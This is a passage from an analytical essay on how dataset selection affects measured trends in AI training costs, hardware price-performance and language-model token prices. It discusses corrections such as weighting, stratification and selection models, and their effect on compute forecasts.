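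Cottier and colleagues preferred the top-ten rule partly because it needs complete data only on the leading models. They found similar growth rates when they kept three, five or 20 models at each date instead of ten, and called the result "moderately robust".

Other measures of cost gave similar rates, each from a slightly different set of models.

| Measure of cost | Models | Growth a year | 90% interval |
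|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost, plus energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
| Cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x |
| Full purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x |

Training costs grew 2.4x a year while training runs got 1.2x longer each year, which implies that the purchase price of the hardware for each run grew only 2.0x a year. Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference between 2.0x and 2.5x to the different models in each analysis.

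### Models trained on Google's chips

Leaving out models trained on Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), made the largest difference. Google did not sell TPUs at the time, so Cottier and colleagues estimated each chip's cost as the geometric mean of a low figure, based on manufacturing costs, and a high figure, based on the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. For the first TPU version, these figures were $2,650 and $11,263.

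The higher growth rate without TPUs could come from errors in these estimates or from the change in the sample. A rough calculation helps to separate them. The slope is 0.38 OOM a year for all 41 models and 0.47 for the 22 without TPUs. If the two groups have similar average dates, date ranges and costs, the 19 excluded models must have a slope of about 0.28, or 1.9x a year:

(22 × 0.47 + 19 × 0.28) / 41 ≈ 0.38

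Errors in estimated chip costs could explain the whole gap between 0.28 and 0.47 only if the underestimate grew by a factor of about 1.5 every year, or about 14-fold between the first TPU in 2015 and the fourth version in 2021. A constant error would have much less effect, since it would change the trend's slope only if the share of models trained on TPUs changed over time.

Some drift is plausible because the estimates put every version of the TPU at about $5,000, while the Nvidia chips used for comparison rose from $5,000 in 2014 to $15,000 in 2020. If TPU costs had risen at the same rate, the slope for all 41 models would be about 0.42 OOM (2.6x) a year. That would close less than half of the gap, so the change in the sample probably matters at least as much.

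One reason may be the exclusion of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained on TPUs in 2017. Removing an expensive run that early in the window makes the trend line steeper. The 3.0x rate is also a poor estimate for the whole frontier because it omits much of the work of one of the largest developers.

### The billion-dollar forecast

GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the dataset, at an estimated $40 million. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from its release in March 2023 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That is 3.8 years later:

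$40 million × 2.4³·⁸ ≈ $1.1 billion

| Cost in March 2023 | Growth a year | Cost at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.0x (low end of the interval) | $0.6 billion |
| $40 million | 2.4x | $1.1 billion |
| $40 million | 2.9x (high end of the interval) | $2.3 billion |
| $40 million | 3.0x (without TPUs) | $2.6 billion |
| $80 million | 2.4x | $2.2 billion |

The last row doubles the starting cost because estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. The starting cost is less certain than the growth rate. For models trained on chips other than TPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. With growth of 2.4x a year, that range becomes $0.3 billion to $4.5 billion.

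The cost estimates could be checked against reported costs for only two models, BLOOM and OPT-175B. The estimate was $0.8 million for BLOOM, whose final run probably cost about $1.2 million, and $0.7 million for OPT-175B, which cost about $2 million. Both models were openly released by developers unusually willing to publish details, so these comparisons are weak evidence about closed models, but they suggest the estimates may be too low.

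The forecast also depends on what counts as the cost of a model. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, 20 times the value it lost during training. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. The trend implies a cost of only about $190 million at the end of 2024.

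Company spending has since grown faster than 2.4x a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about 4x a year, and OpenAI's grew 3x. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they do not show what any one training run cost.

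The 2024 method can give a rough cost for recent training runs. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Cottier and colleagues' allowances for servers and networking raise this to about $52,000 a chip, or $1.93 per hour of use. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At an assumed 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $130 million, excluding energy.

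Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, according to Anthropic's December disclosure, so their final runs probably cost far less than $1 billion. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have cost about $670 million in July 2025, compared with about $300 million on the trend. A billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 is therefore plausible, but it would be weak evidence of what a typical leading model costs.

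### Which chips enter a price-performance trend

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. Its measured growth rate depends on which chips the analyst includes and whether popular chips get more weight.

Epoch AI's original study combined two existing lists into a dataset of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for all 470, every 2.07 years for the 26 that researchers had used to train well-known models, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month.

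| Sample | Period | Growth in price-performance a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32% |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 40% |
| Best GPU each month (57) | 2006–2021 | 26% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% |

The price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning seems to have improved faster than that of GPUs overall partly because researchers changed what they bought. Their older GPUs were average for their time, while their newest were among the best. The two trends differ by 0.024 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.3-fold over 15 years. A move from average chips to chips with 2.3 times the average price-performance would be enough to produce that gap. Epoch AI considered the rate for all GPUs a more reliable guide to hardware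 progress. The difference was also not statistically significant, since the confidence interval for the doubling time of the 26 machine-learning GPUs runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years.

Missing prices did not seem to distort the result. Epoch AI had performance figures for 1,848 GPUs, and performance grew at almost the same rate in this larger group as among the GPUs with known prices. Those with known prices tended to be more powerful, but a constant difference would not affect the slope. This comparison cannot show whether the missing prices followed a different trend.

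Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 GPUs for *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, the source of the next two rates in the table. They argued that earlier datasets gave too much weight to chips that few people used. Restricting the list to Nvidia's data-centre products made it more relevant to AI companies, but it also excluded chips from Nvidia's competitors.

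They then kept only the most powerful GPU each year. Its 16-bit performance grew 69% a year, compared with 62% for all 102, but its price also rose faster, by 23% a year instead of 15%. Dividing performance by price reverses the order:

1.69 / 1.23 ≈ 1.37 and 1.62 / 1.15 ≈ 1.41

A sample of top chips therefore makes progress look faster in performance and slower in price-performance. The choice of top chip also depended on which prices were available. For 2023, the researchers used one version of the H100 in this analysis and another in a comparison that did not need prices.

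Part of the 16-bit growth comes from a change in chip design. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit operations before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit performance for earlier GPUs. The trend therefore includes a one-time jump from the introduction of 16-bit hardware.

Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, looked at leading data-centre hardware. According to Epoch AI, Rahman adjusted for inflation and included the cost of the server around each GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the GPU price alone, without adjusting for inflation, so the two studies cover different costs as well as different chips.

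Epoch AI's latest study weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 accounted for 53% of spending and Google's TPU v6e for 3%, although the TPU had 2.5 times the price-performance. Weighted by spending, the chips sold that quarter averaged 2.3 times the price-performance of an H100, whereas a simple average of the six categories in Epoch AI's data would be about 3.0 times.

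Weighting suits a study of what companies buy, but it also means that price-performance can rise because buyers switch to better chips, even if no new chip appears. The 49% rate has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% and averages two different periods. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

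Prices for Google's and Amazon's in-house chips are closer to what the companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. This makes the in-house chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. The difference would bias the growth rate if the in-house chips' share of spending changed.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Companies charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. To measure how fast prices fall, analysts usually fix a performance level and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

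In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of reaching a given performance level fell on six benchmarks. It used the scores of record-setting models on each benchmark as the performance levels. For each level, it went through the models that scored at least that high in order of release and kept only those cheaper than every earlier one. The fitted prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

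The choice of benchmark alone can change the rate severalfold. The table shows the rates implied by Epoch AI's fitted lines for the original GPT-4, which cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023.

| Benchmark | Cheapest model to match GPT-4 | Its price per million tokens | Fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 16x |
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | 37x |
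| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 42x |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | 76x |

All four lines start with the same model at the same price, but small, cheap models matched GPT-4 sooner on some tests than on others. On HumanEval, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% to GPT-4's 67%. It therefore counted as a GPT-4-level model three months later at less than a tenth of the price, although few users would have considered the two models equal.

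The 900x rate comes from matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it rests on four models released within seven months.

| Model | Release | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 61% | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

Phi 4 only just reached the required score. If it had scored one point lower, DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18 would have taken its place, and the fitted price decline would have been about 150x a year. Epoch AI found that two evaluations of the same model on this benchmark differed by 2.9 points on average, so chance could easily have determined whether Phi 4 qualified.

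When a price series keeps only the cheapest qualifying model, a cheap model can qualify by luck because its score is slightly too high, then stay in the series until a cheaper one appears. The series also leaves out periods when the lowest price did not fall. For example, Phi 4 was still the cheapest qualifying model on 5 February 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash came out. Adding Phi 4's unchanged price on that date would lower the 900x rate to about 570x.

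Epoch AI also required at least four entries before it reported a rate. That avoids fitting lines to two or three models, but it can exclude levels at which prices rarely fell, which would raise the median rate.

Prices tend to fall faster for higher levels of performance, partly because models reached those levels later. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year, and rates increased even for levels that models had reached earlier. Epoch AI took this as a sign that price declines had recently sped up.

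Short series can also overstate how fast prices fall if the first model to reach a capability level is unusually expensive. If the price of that level falls 10x a year and also drops fivefold once, when competitors catch up in the first six months, it falls 500-fold over two years, or 22x a year. Over the first six months alone, it falls 16-fold, equivalent to 250x a year.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate many more tokens, which makes their price per token misleading. For the models it kept, it checked six trends using the full cost of running the benchmark. The largest difference was in a trend where cost fell 200x a year while price per token fell 400x. Leaving out reasoning models also removes many of the most capable models from late 2024 onwards, so the results provide little evidence about the price of frontier performance after that.

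Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. It also analysed open models separately to control for the effect of competition. It cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer to mathematics problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23 a year on AIME 2024.

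*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked prices within market tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, a fall of only 1.9x and 1.6x a year. Most of the gap between these rates and Epoch AI's is probably because Du tracked the price of a tier rather than the price of a fixed level of capability. An economy model in 2026 is far better than one from 2023, and a tier's average price does not show that improvement. Du's rates are more useful for predicting what a customer who always buys from the same tier will pay per token, while Epoch AI's are more useful for predicting when a task that a model can already do will become cheap.

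### What happened to microprocessor prices

Economists faced a similar problem with computer chips. According to the official US producer price index, microprocessor prices fell by 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimated that they fell by 42% a year after adjusting for performance. Over four years, the price of a given level of performance would fall by 22% at the official rate and by 89% at the adjusted rate.

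The official index used a matched-model method, which compares each product's price with its price in the previous period. This avoids judging the quality of different products, but it misses price falls that come from new products. If Intel released a $300 chip every year, each twice as fast as the last, and never changed the price of the old ones, a matched-model index would show no change, even though the price of a given amount of performance would halve every year.

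The method had worked well while Intel kept cutting the prices of its older chips. All desktop chips Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but that share fell to about 60% for chips from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% for those from 2010 to 2012. The index therefore became biased even though its method stayed the same, and it greatly overstated the slowdown.

Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then compares prices at equal quality. They measured quality with standard performance tests. When they used technical features such as clock speed in place of these tests, the estimated decline in prices slowed sharply after 2004, much as in the official index, because Intel had stopped raising clock speeds and was improving its chips in other ways.

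They had no sales figures for individual chips, so they could not give less weight to old chips that few people still bought. Instead, they used only prices from each chip's first year on the market. Epoch AI has sales estimates in its latest hardware study and can weight by spending directly.

Byrne and colleagues' own sample was also selective, because only 177 chips, about half, had test scores. These chips cost more at launch than the others. To check for bias, they calculated matched-model indexes for both groups and found similar price declines of 5% and 4% a year from 2009 to 2013. This is weak reassurance for those years, because the check relies on the matched-model method, which they had shown to be unreliable.

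The same error would occur with language model prices. In Epoch AI's series, the price of GPT-3-level performance on MMLU fell about 860-fold, from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024. Only two of the eight price falls in the series were cuts to an existing model, GPT-3 from $60 to $20 and Llama 2 7B from $0.20 to $0.13. An index that followed only the listed price of each model in the series would capture just those two cuts, which together amount to less than a fivefold fall.

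## Reweighting, stratification and sensitivity analysis

Byrne and colleagues could correct the microprocessor price index because they had performance scores for new and old chips, which the official method ignored. Other corrections for selection also need outside information, either about the missing entries or about how the recorded ones came to be included, and compilers of AI datasets seldom have it.

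### Inverse-probability weighting

Survey statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of entry that were less likely to be included. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* gives the example of people who each have a 25% chance of entering a dataset. Counting each included person four times brings their total to about the number of such people in the population.

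Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, give the formula for an average:

estimated average = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the value of entry i, πᵢ is its chance of inclusion, and the sums run over the entries in the sample. To fit a trend, an analyst uses the same weights, 1/πᵢ, in the least-squares calculation.

Suppose a field produces 10 large and 40 small models every year, and each small model uses a tenth as much compute as a large one. A list includes every large model, but a small model's chance of inclusion falls from 50% to 10% over five years.

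| | At the start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the list | 10 large, 20 small | 10 large, 4 small |
| Unweighted average, relative to the large models | −0.67 OOM | −0.29 OOM |
| Weight of each small model | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted average, relative to the large models | −0.80 OOM | −0.80 OOM |

Without weights, true growth of 4x a year would look like about 4.8x. The weights remove this error but make the estimate less precise. For example, a tenfold error in the compute of one small model at the end of the period changes that year's average by 0.2 orders of magnitude with weights and 0.07 without.

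The method works only if the analyst knows or can estimate each entry's chance of inclusion, and if that chance is above zero for every kind of entry. Hand-collected AI datasets usually meet neither condition. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov point out in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art* that no selection probabilities exist when nobody drew the sample at random. According to Chen and colleagues, analysts can't estimate them from the sample alone either, because they also need information about the rest of the population.

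Chen and colleagues get this information from a second, randomly drawn sample that records the same characteristics but not the outcome. For AI models, this could be a random sample of each year's machine learning papers, with their dates, subjects and authors' employers. It would not need compute figures, but it would miss models that companies never wrote about.

Chen and colleagues also assume that an entry's chance of inclusion does not depend on its outcome once the analyst accounts for its other recorded characteristics. Epoch AI's cost criterion breaks this assumption, because models that use more compute cost more to train. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) lets the chance of inclusion depend on the outcome, but the analyst must then assume a formula for that dependence and still needs the random sample.

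Weighting cannot correct for models with no chance of inclusion, such as those below a fixed compute floor or those a company keeps secret, because they have no entries to weight. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) notes that this problem would remain even if the analyst knew each sampled entry's exact chance of inclusion.

Compilers could avoid some of these difficulties by drawing a small random sample alongside the main list. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested this on benchmarks for AI agents, using 10% of the tasks. Choosing tasks of middling difficulty helps to rank agents, but estimates from those tasks of the cost of running the full benchmark were 20% too low on the programming benchmark SWE-bench and 17% too low on CORE-Bench. A separate random sample of tasks reduced the error to 1% and 4%, although its estimate for a third benchmark, SciCode,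 was still 15% too low. For a compute trend, compilers could estimate the compute used in a few dozen randomly chosen papers from each year and compare the results with their main list.

### Stratification

An analyst who does not know each entry's chance of inclusion can still divide the entries into groups and stop changes in the groups' shares from affecting the trend. Suppose compute grows 4x a year, or 0.602 OOM, in each of two groups of models. Models in the higher group use ten times as much compute as those in the lower group, and the higher group's share of the list rises steadily from 10% to 80% over five years.

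| Year | Share in the higher group | Average of all entries (log₁₀ FLOP) | Average with both shares fixed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.10 | 22.50 |
| 1 | 24% | 22.84 | 23.10 |
| 2 | 38% | 23.58 | 23.70 |
| 3 | 52% | 24.33 | 24.31 |
| 4 | 66% | 25.07 | 24.91 |
| 5 | 80% | 25.81 | 25.51 |

The rising share adds 0.7 OOM in five years, or 0.14 a year, so a single line through all the entries has a slope of 0.742 OOM, or about 5.5x a year. Fixing the shares restores the 4x. The analyst can get the same result by fitting

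log₁₀ y = a + cG + bt

where G is 1 for the higher group and 0 for the lower one. The coefficient c takes up the constant gap between the groups, leaving b to measure the growth they share.

If the field really did move towards larger models, 5.5x is the correct growth rate for the average model. If compilers only got better at finding the group of larger models, the correct rate is 4x. Any fixed shares give 4x here because both groups grow at the same rate. If the groups instead grew 4x and 6x a year, equal shares would give 4.9x, and an 80% share for the faster group would give 5.5x.

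Analysts should not define the groups by compute itself, because growth within each group would then look too slow. If they divided models at 10²³ FLOP, for example, new models would increasingly fall in the upper group instead of the lower one as compute grew. Stratification also does not correct for selection within a group.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines by subject for 2009 to 2022.

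| Subject | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 months | 4.0x |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 months | 5.7x |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 months | 6.3x |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 months | 3.4x |

The interval for games includes negative values because compute fell over time in some resampled datasets, and a falling trend has a negative doubling time. The interval for the slope is easier to interpret and runs from 0.0 to 1.1 OOM a year, or no growth to nearly 13x. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the data might be too sparse, or that different games might in effect be separate fields.

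A rough check suggests that the changing mix of subjects had little effect on the overall trend. Averaging the fitted slopes for vision, language and other subjects, weighted by number of models, gives a doubling time of 5.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues found 5.6 months for all models from 2010 to 2022.

### METR's task weights

Weights can also stop groups of similar entries from dominating an estimate. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 related tasks. METR multiplies each task's contribution to the fitted success curve by one over the square root of its family's size.

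| Tasks in the family | Total weight if all tasks count equally | Total weight under METR's rule | Total weight if all families count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

METR's rule is a compromise. If the results on n tasks all have a correlation of r with one another, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent tasks. This equals the square root of n when r is 1/(√n + 1), which is 0.2 for a family of 16 and 0.33 for a family of four. METR's weights therefore suit families whose results are moderately correlated. Weighting all tasks equally would suit unrelated tasks, and weighting all families equally would suit tasks that are almost copies of one another.

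Removing the weights changed METR's time horizons by less than 10%. The weights reduce the effect of repetition, but they don't make the 80 task families representative of software work.

### Quantile, truncated and selection models

Three other kinds of regression each address a particular selection problem. In the formulas below, y is the base-10 logarithm of compute.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Main assumption |
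|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | The target is the upper part of the field, or a few outliers distort the average | The list represents each year's whole distribution |
| Truncated regression | The list leaves out every model below a known floor | Values scatter around the trend in a normal distribution with constant spread |
| Heckman's selection model | Some models have no compute figure, for reasons related to their compute | The unexplained parts of compute and disclosure follow a joint normal distribution |

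Quantile regression fits a line through a chosen percentile of the data, such as the 90th. For the 90th percentile, each unit of distance above the line counts nine times as much as a unit below it, so about a tenth of the points end up above the line. Raising a point that is already above the line does not change the fit, which limits the influence of extreme models.

The line still describes the list rather than the whole field. Suppose a list is complete at first but later includes only the larger half of the field. The list's 90th percentile is then the field's 95th percentile. If log compute is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, this change alone raises the line by 0.36 OOM.

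Truncated regression can correct the flattening caused by a fixed floor. It finds the values of a, b and s that make the listed values most likely, given that every one of them had to exceed the floor c. Each entry contributes

φ((y − a − bt)/s) / (s × [1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/s)])

where s is the spread around the trend, and φ and Φ again come from the standard normal distribution. The denominator accounts for the models that the floor removed. When the floor is two standard deviations above the average, the list contains only about 2% of the field, so the result relies heavily on the assumed shape of the other 98%.

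Heckman's selection model adds a second equation for whether a value is available. The average log compute of models with a known figure is then

a + bt + r × s × λ(v), where λ(v) = φ(v)/Φ(v)

Here Φ(v) is the chance that a figure is available, and r is the correlation between the unexplained parts of compute and disclosure. If developers of larger models disclose less, r is negative. Suppose r is −0.5, s is 1 OOM and the share of models with a figure falls from 90% to 30% over five years. The average of the known figures then falls a further 0.48 OOM below the true average, so true growth of 5x a year looks like about 4x.

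A selection model could suit Epoch AI's database, where most entries have a release date but no compute figure. To reliably separate changes in disclosure from changes in growth, the analyst also needs a variable that affects disclosure but not compute, such as a conference rule requiring authors to report compute. The method cannot account for AI models missing from the database altogether.

### Technology datasets outside AI

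Researchers who forecast the costs of other technologies face similar problems. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compiled data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They included every series they could find that covered both production and either cost or price for at least ten years without a gap.

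This rule excludes any technology that companies abandoned after a few years. Nagy and colleagues also note that production rarely fell much for the technologies in their database, as one would expect if the failures were missing. They argue that using many independent datasets helps make biases random instead of systematic, but adding datasets does not correct the bias if the same rule selects for survivors in all of them.

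Studies of public investment have the same problem. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) notes that a database of completed projects leaves out those proposed but never undertaken. It describes this bias as difficult, and sometimes impossible, to handle statistically, because a project that never happened has no final cost.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because they wanted to study technologies that were improving.

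Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to some past year and comparing it with what happened later. Each forecast used the six most recent years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. But they had used each technology's full history to decide whether to keep it, so the tests excluded technologies that had seemed promising at first and then stopped improving. An analyst would create the same problem by testing a 2018 compute forecast on a list that included models Epoch AI marked as notable only after 2018.

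Long series also counted for more, because they allow forecasts from more starting years. The series for US milk covers 79 years and provides 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about 20%, although milk is only one of 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time on a random half of the technologies, and found the same pattern of errors. These checks show that no small group of technologies determined the result, but they can't show how including the missing technologies would have changed it.

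Nagy and colleagues handled the series' different lengths with a mixed-effects model, which treats each technology's forecast errors as a random variation on a common pattern. Estimates for a short series can therefore also use data from the others. The model needed three extra parameters instead of 124.

Their hindcasts also showed that one formula fitted past costs well but made large errors in later years. Such tests are uncommon, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), which examined 327 articles in full and found only 25 that clearly described their methods and data and measured accuracy on held-out data.

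*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used data on 51 technologies, again mostly from that database. The researchers acknowledge that the database is not a representative sample, because its series come from published studies. They left out near-duplicates and some very long series that would have dominated the errors, but kept a 78-year series for milk.

### The limits of bootstrap intervals

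Many of the confidence intervals in AI trend studies come from the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the existing entries, allowing repeats, and refits the trend. Sevilla and colleagues did this 1,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. The range estimates how much the trend might have varied if the same selection process had produced a different dataset.

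Resampling draws only from entries on the list, so the interval does not account for entries that could never have been listed. In the stratification example, suppose compute within each group has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The 95% interval for the pooled trend would run from about 5.0x to 6.1x a year with 600 entries and narrow to between 5.3x and 5.7x with 6,000, even if the true rate was 4x and the excess came only from changes in the compilers' coverage.

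The bootstrap can also make an estimate look too precise if it treats related entries as independent. METR avoids this by resampling task families first, then tasks within them, and then attempts at each task. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) warns that resampling individual products does not remove the dependence between products from one manufacturer or between variants of one design. For AI models, an analyst could resample developers instead of individual models.

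For trends in record-setting models, the bootstrap poorly estimates how much higher the record might have been. No resample can contain a training run larger than the largest one in the dataset, and about 37% of resamples leave that run out.

For models that no list contains, an analyst can instead calculate how many would have to be missing to change the conclusion. Suppose the fitted growth rate is 5x a year over five years, and the true rate might be 4x. The listed models' average log compute would then have to rise by 0.48 orders of magnitude more than the whole field's over the five years. If the missing models used a tenth as much compute as the listed ones, their share of the field would have to rise from zero to 48%. If they used a hundredth as much, a rise to 24% would be enough.

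### Reporting results from many selections

Sensitivity analysis covers choices that the bootstrap leaves out. Before seeing any results, the analyst fixes the target quantity and writes down the reasonable options for each choice, then fits the trend under every combination of options. For example, two start dates, three values of N in a top-N rule, two treatments of outliers and two treatments of uncertain compute figures give 24 fits. The report should include all 24 growth rates, identify the analyst's preferred one and show how much each choice changes the result.

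A sensitivity analysis is better when it varies the choices together rather than one at a time, because they can interact. For example, METR found that the choice of success curve affected time horizons much less once it had corrected for errors in task times.

The analyst decides how many options of each kind to try, so the range of results is not a confidence interval. If the analyst in the stratification example ran the pooled fit with nine start dates and the fit with fixed shares once, the pooled fits would each give about 5.5x a year and the other would give 4x. The median would be about 5.5x only because the analyst ran more pooled fits.

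Some options are also more credible than others. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made its success curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR considers the penalty a mistake, so there is no reason to keep it among the reasonable options. Tests on held-out data can help rank the others, as they did for METR's success curves. But they cannot determine which tasks or models belong in the dataset, because the held-out entries were selected in the same way as the rest.

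## How selection changes forecasts

A forecast extends a fitted line beyond its data, so the effect of an error in the slope grows with the forecast horizon. If the slope is wrong by Δb orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the forecast for h years ahead is wrong by h × Δb OOM. Growth rates of 4x and 5x a year differ by 0.097 OOM a year, but over five years the first multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the second by about 3,100, a threefold gap. Over the same period, Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth in frontier language models, 4x to 6x a year, becomes a nearly eightfold range.

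An error in the starting figure changes every later forecast by the same factor. If an analyst overestimates the latest training run's compute threefold, every later forecast is three times too high. For about the first five years, that error is larger than the one caused by assuming 5x annual growth when the true rate is 4x.

Disagreements about growth rates look smaller when the forecast is a date. At b orders of magnitude per year, growth of G orders of magnitude takes G/b years. A thousandfold increase therefore takes 5.0 years at 4x a year and 4.3 years at 5x, a difference of about eight months.

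### Retrodicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI checked its growth rates by retrodiction, using them to predict what had already happened. It started from GPT-3, which came out in late May 2020 and used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projected the largest training run forward at 4x and 5x a year. The table adds the two rates that Epoch AI obtained from data before mid-2020, and a later model, xAI's Grok 4.

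| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) | Grok 4, July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4x | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5x | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9x (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

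Of the two projections from the rates available in mid-2020, one is 2.6 times too low for GPT-4 and the other is 3.3 times too high. The projections differ by almost a factor of nine for GPT-4 and 50 for Grok 4, though Epoch AI called the range reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

The 4x and 5x rates match more closely partly because Epoch AI estimated them from data up to May 2024, which included both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came later. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute for the largest run grew about 4.3x a year, which supports Epoch AI's range.

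The test cannot show whether a list of notable models is representative. The 3.2x rate described notable models in general, so it could have been correct for them and still underestimated the largest run. The 6.9x rate did describe the frontier, but its failure shows only that early growth did not continue. Even the data from before mid-2020 reflected some hindsight, because Epoch AI's staff were still adding and marking older models in 2024.

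The actual figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is speculative, and its 90% interval includes all four GPT-4 projections. Grok 4 remains the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If the record had grown 4x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, so either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed their largest runs.

### Counting future models above a compute threshold

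Some regulations apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold.

The forecast used 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because that year's entries were probably incomplete. It projected that the total compute available for AI would grow by a median of 4.1x a year. This rate is a weighted average of the growth in total training compute in the dataset (6.3x) and an outside estimate (3.4x), with three times as much weight on the outside estimate. The forecast assigned 40% of the total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

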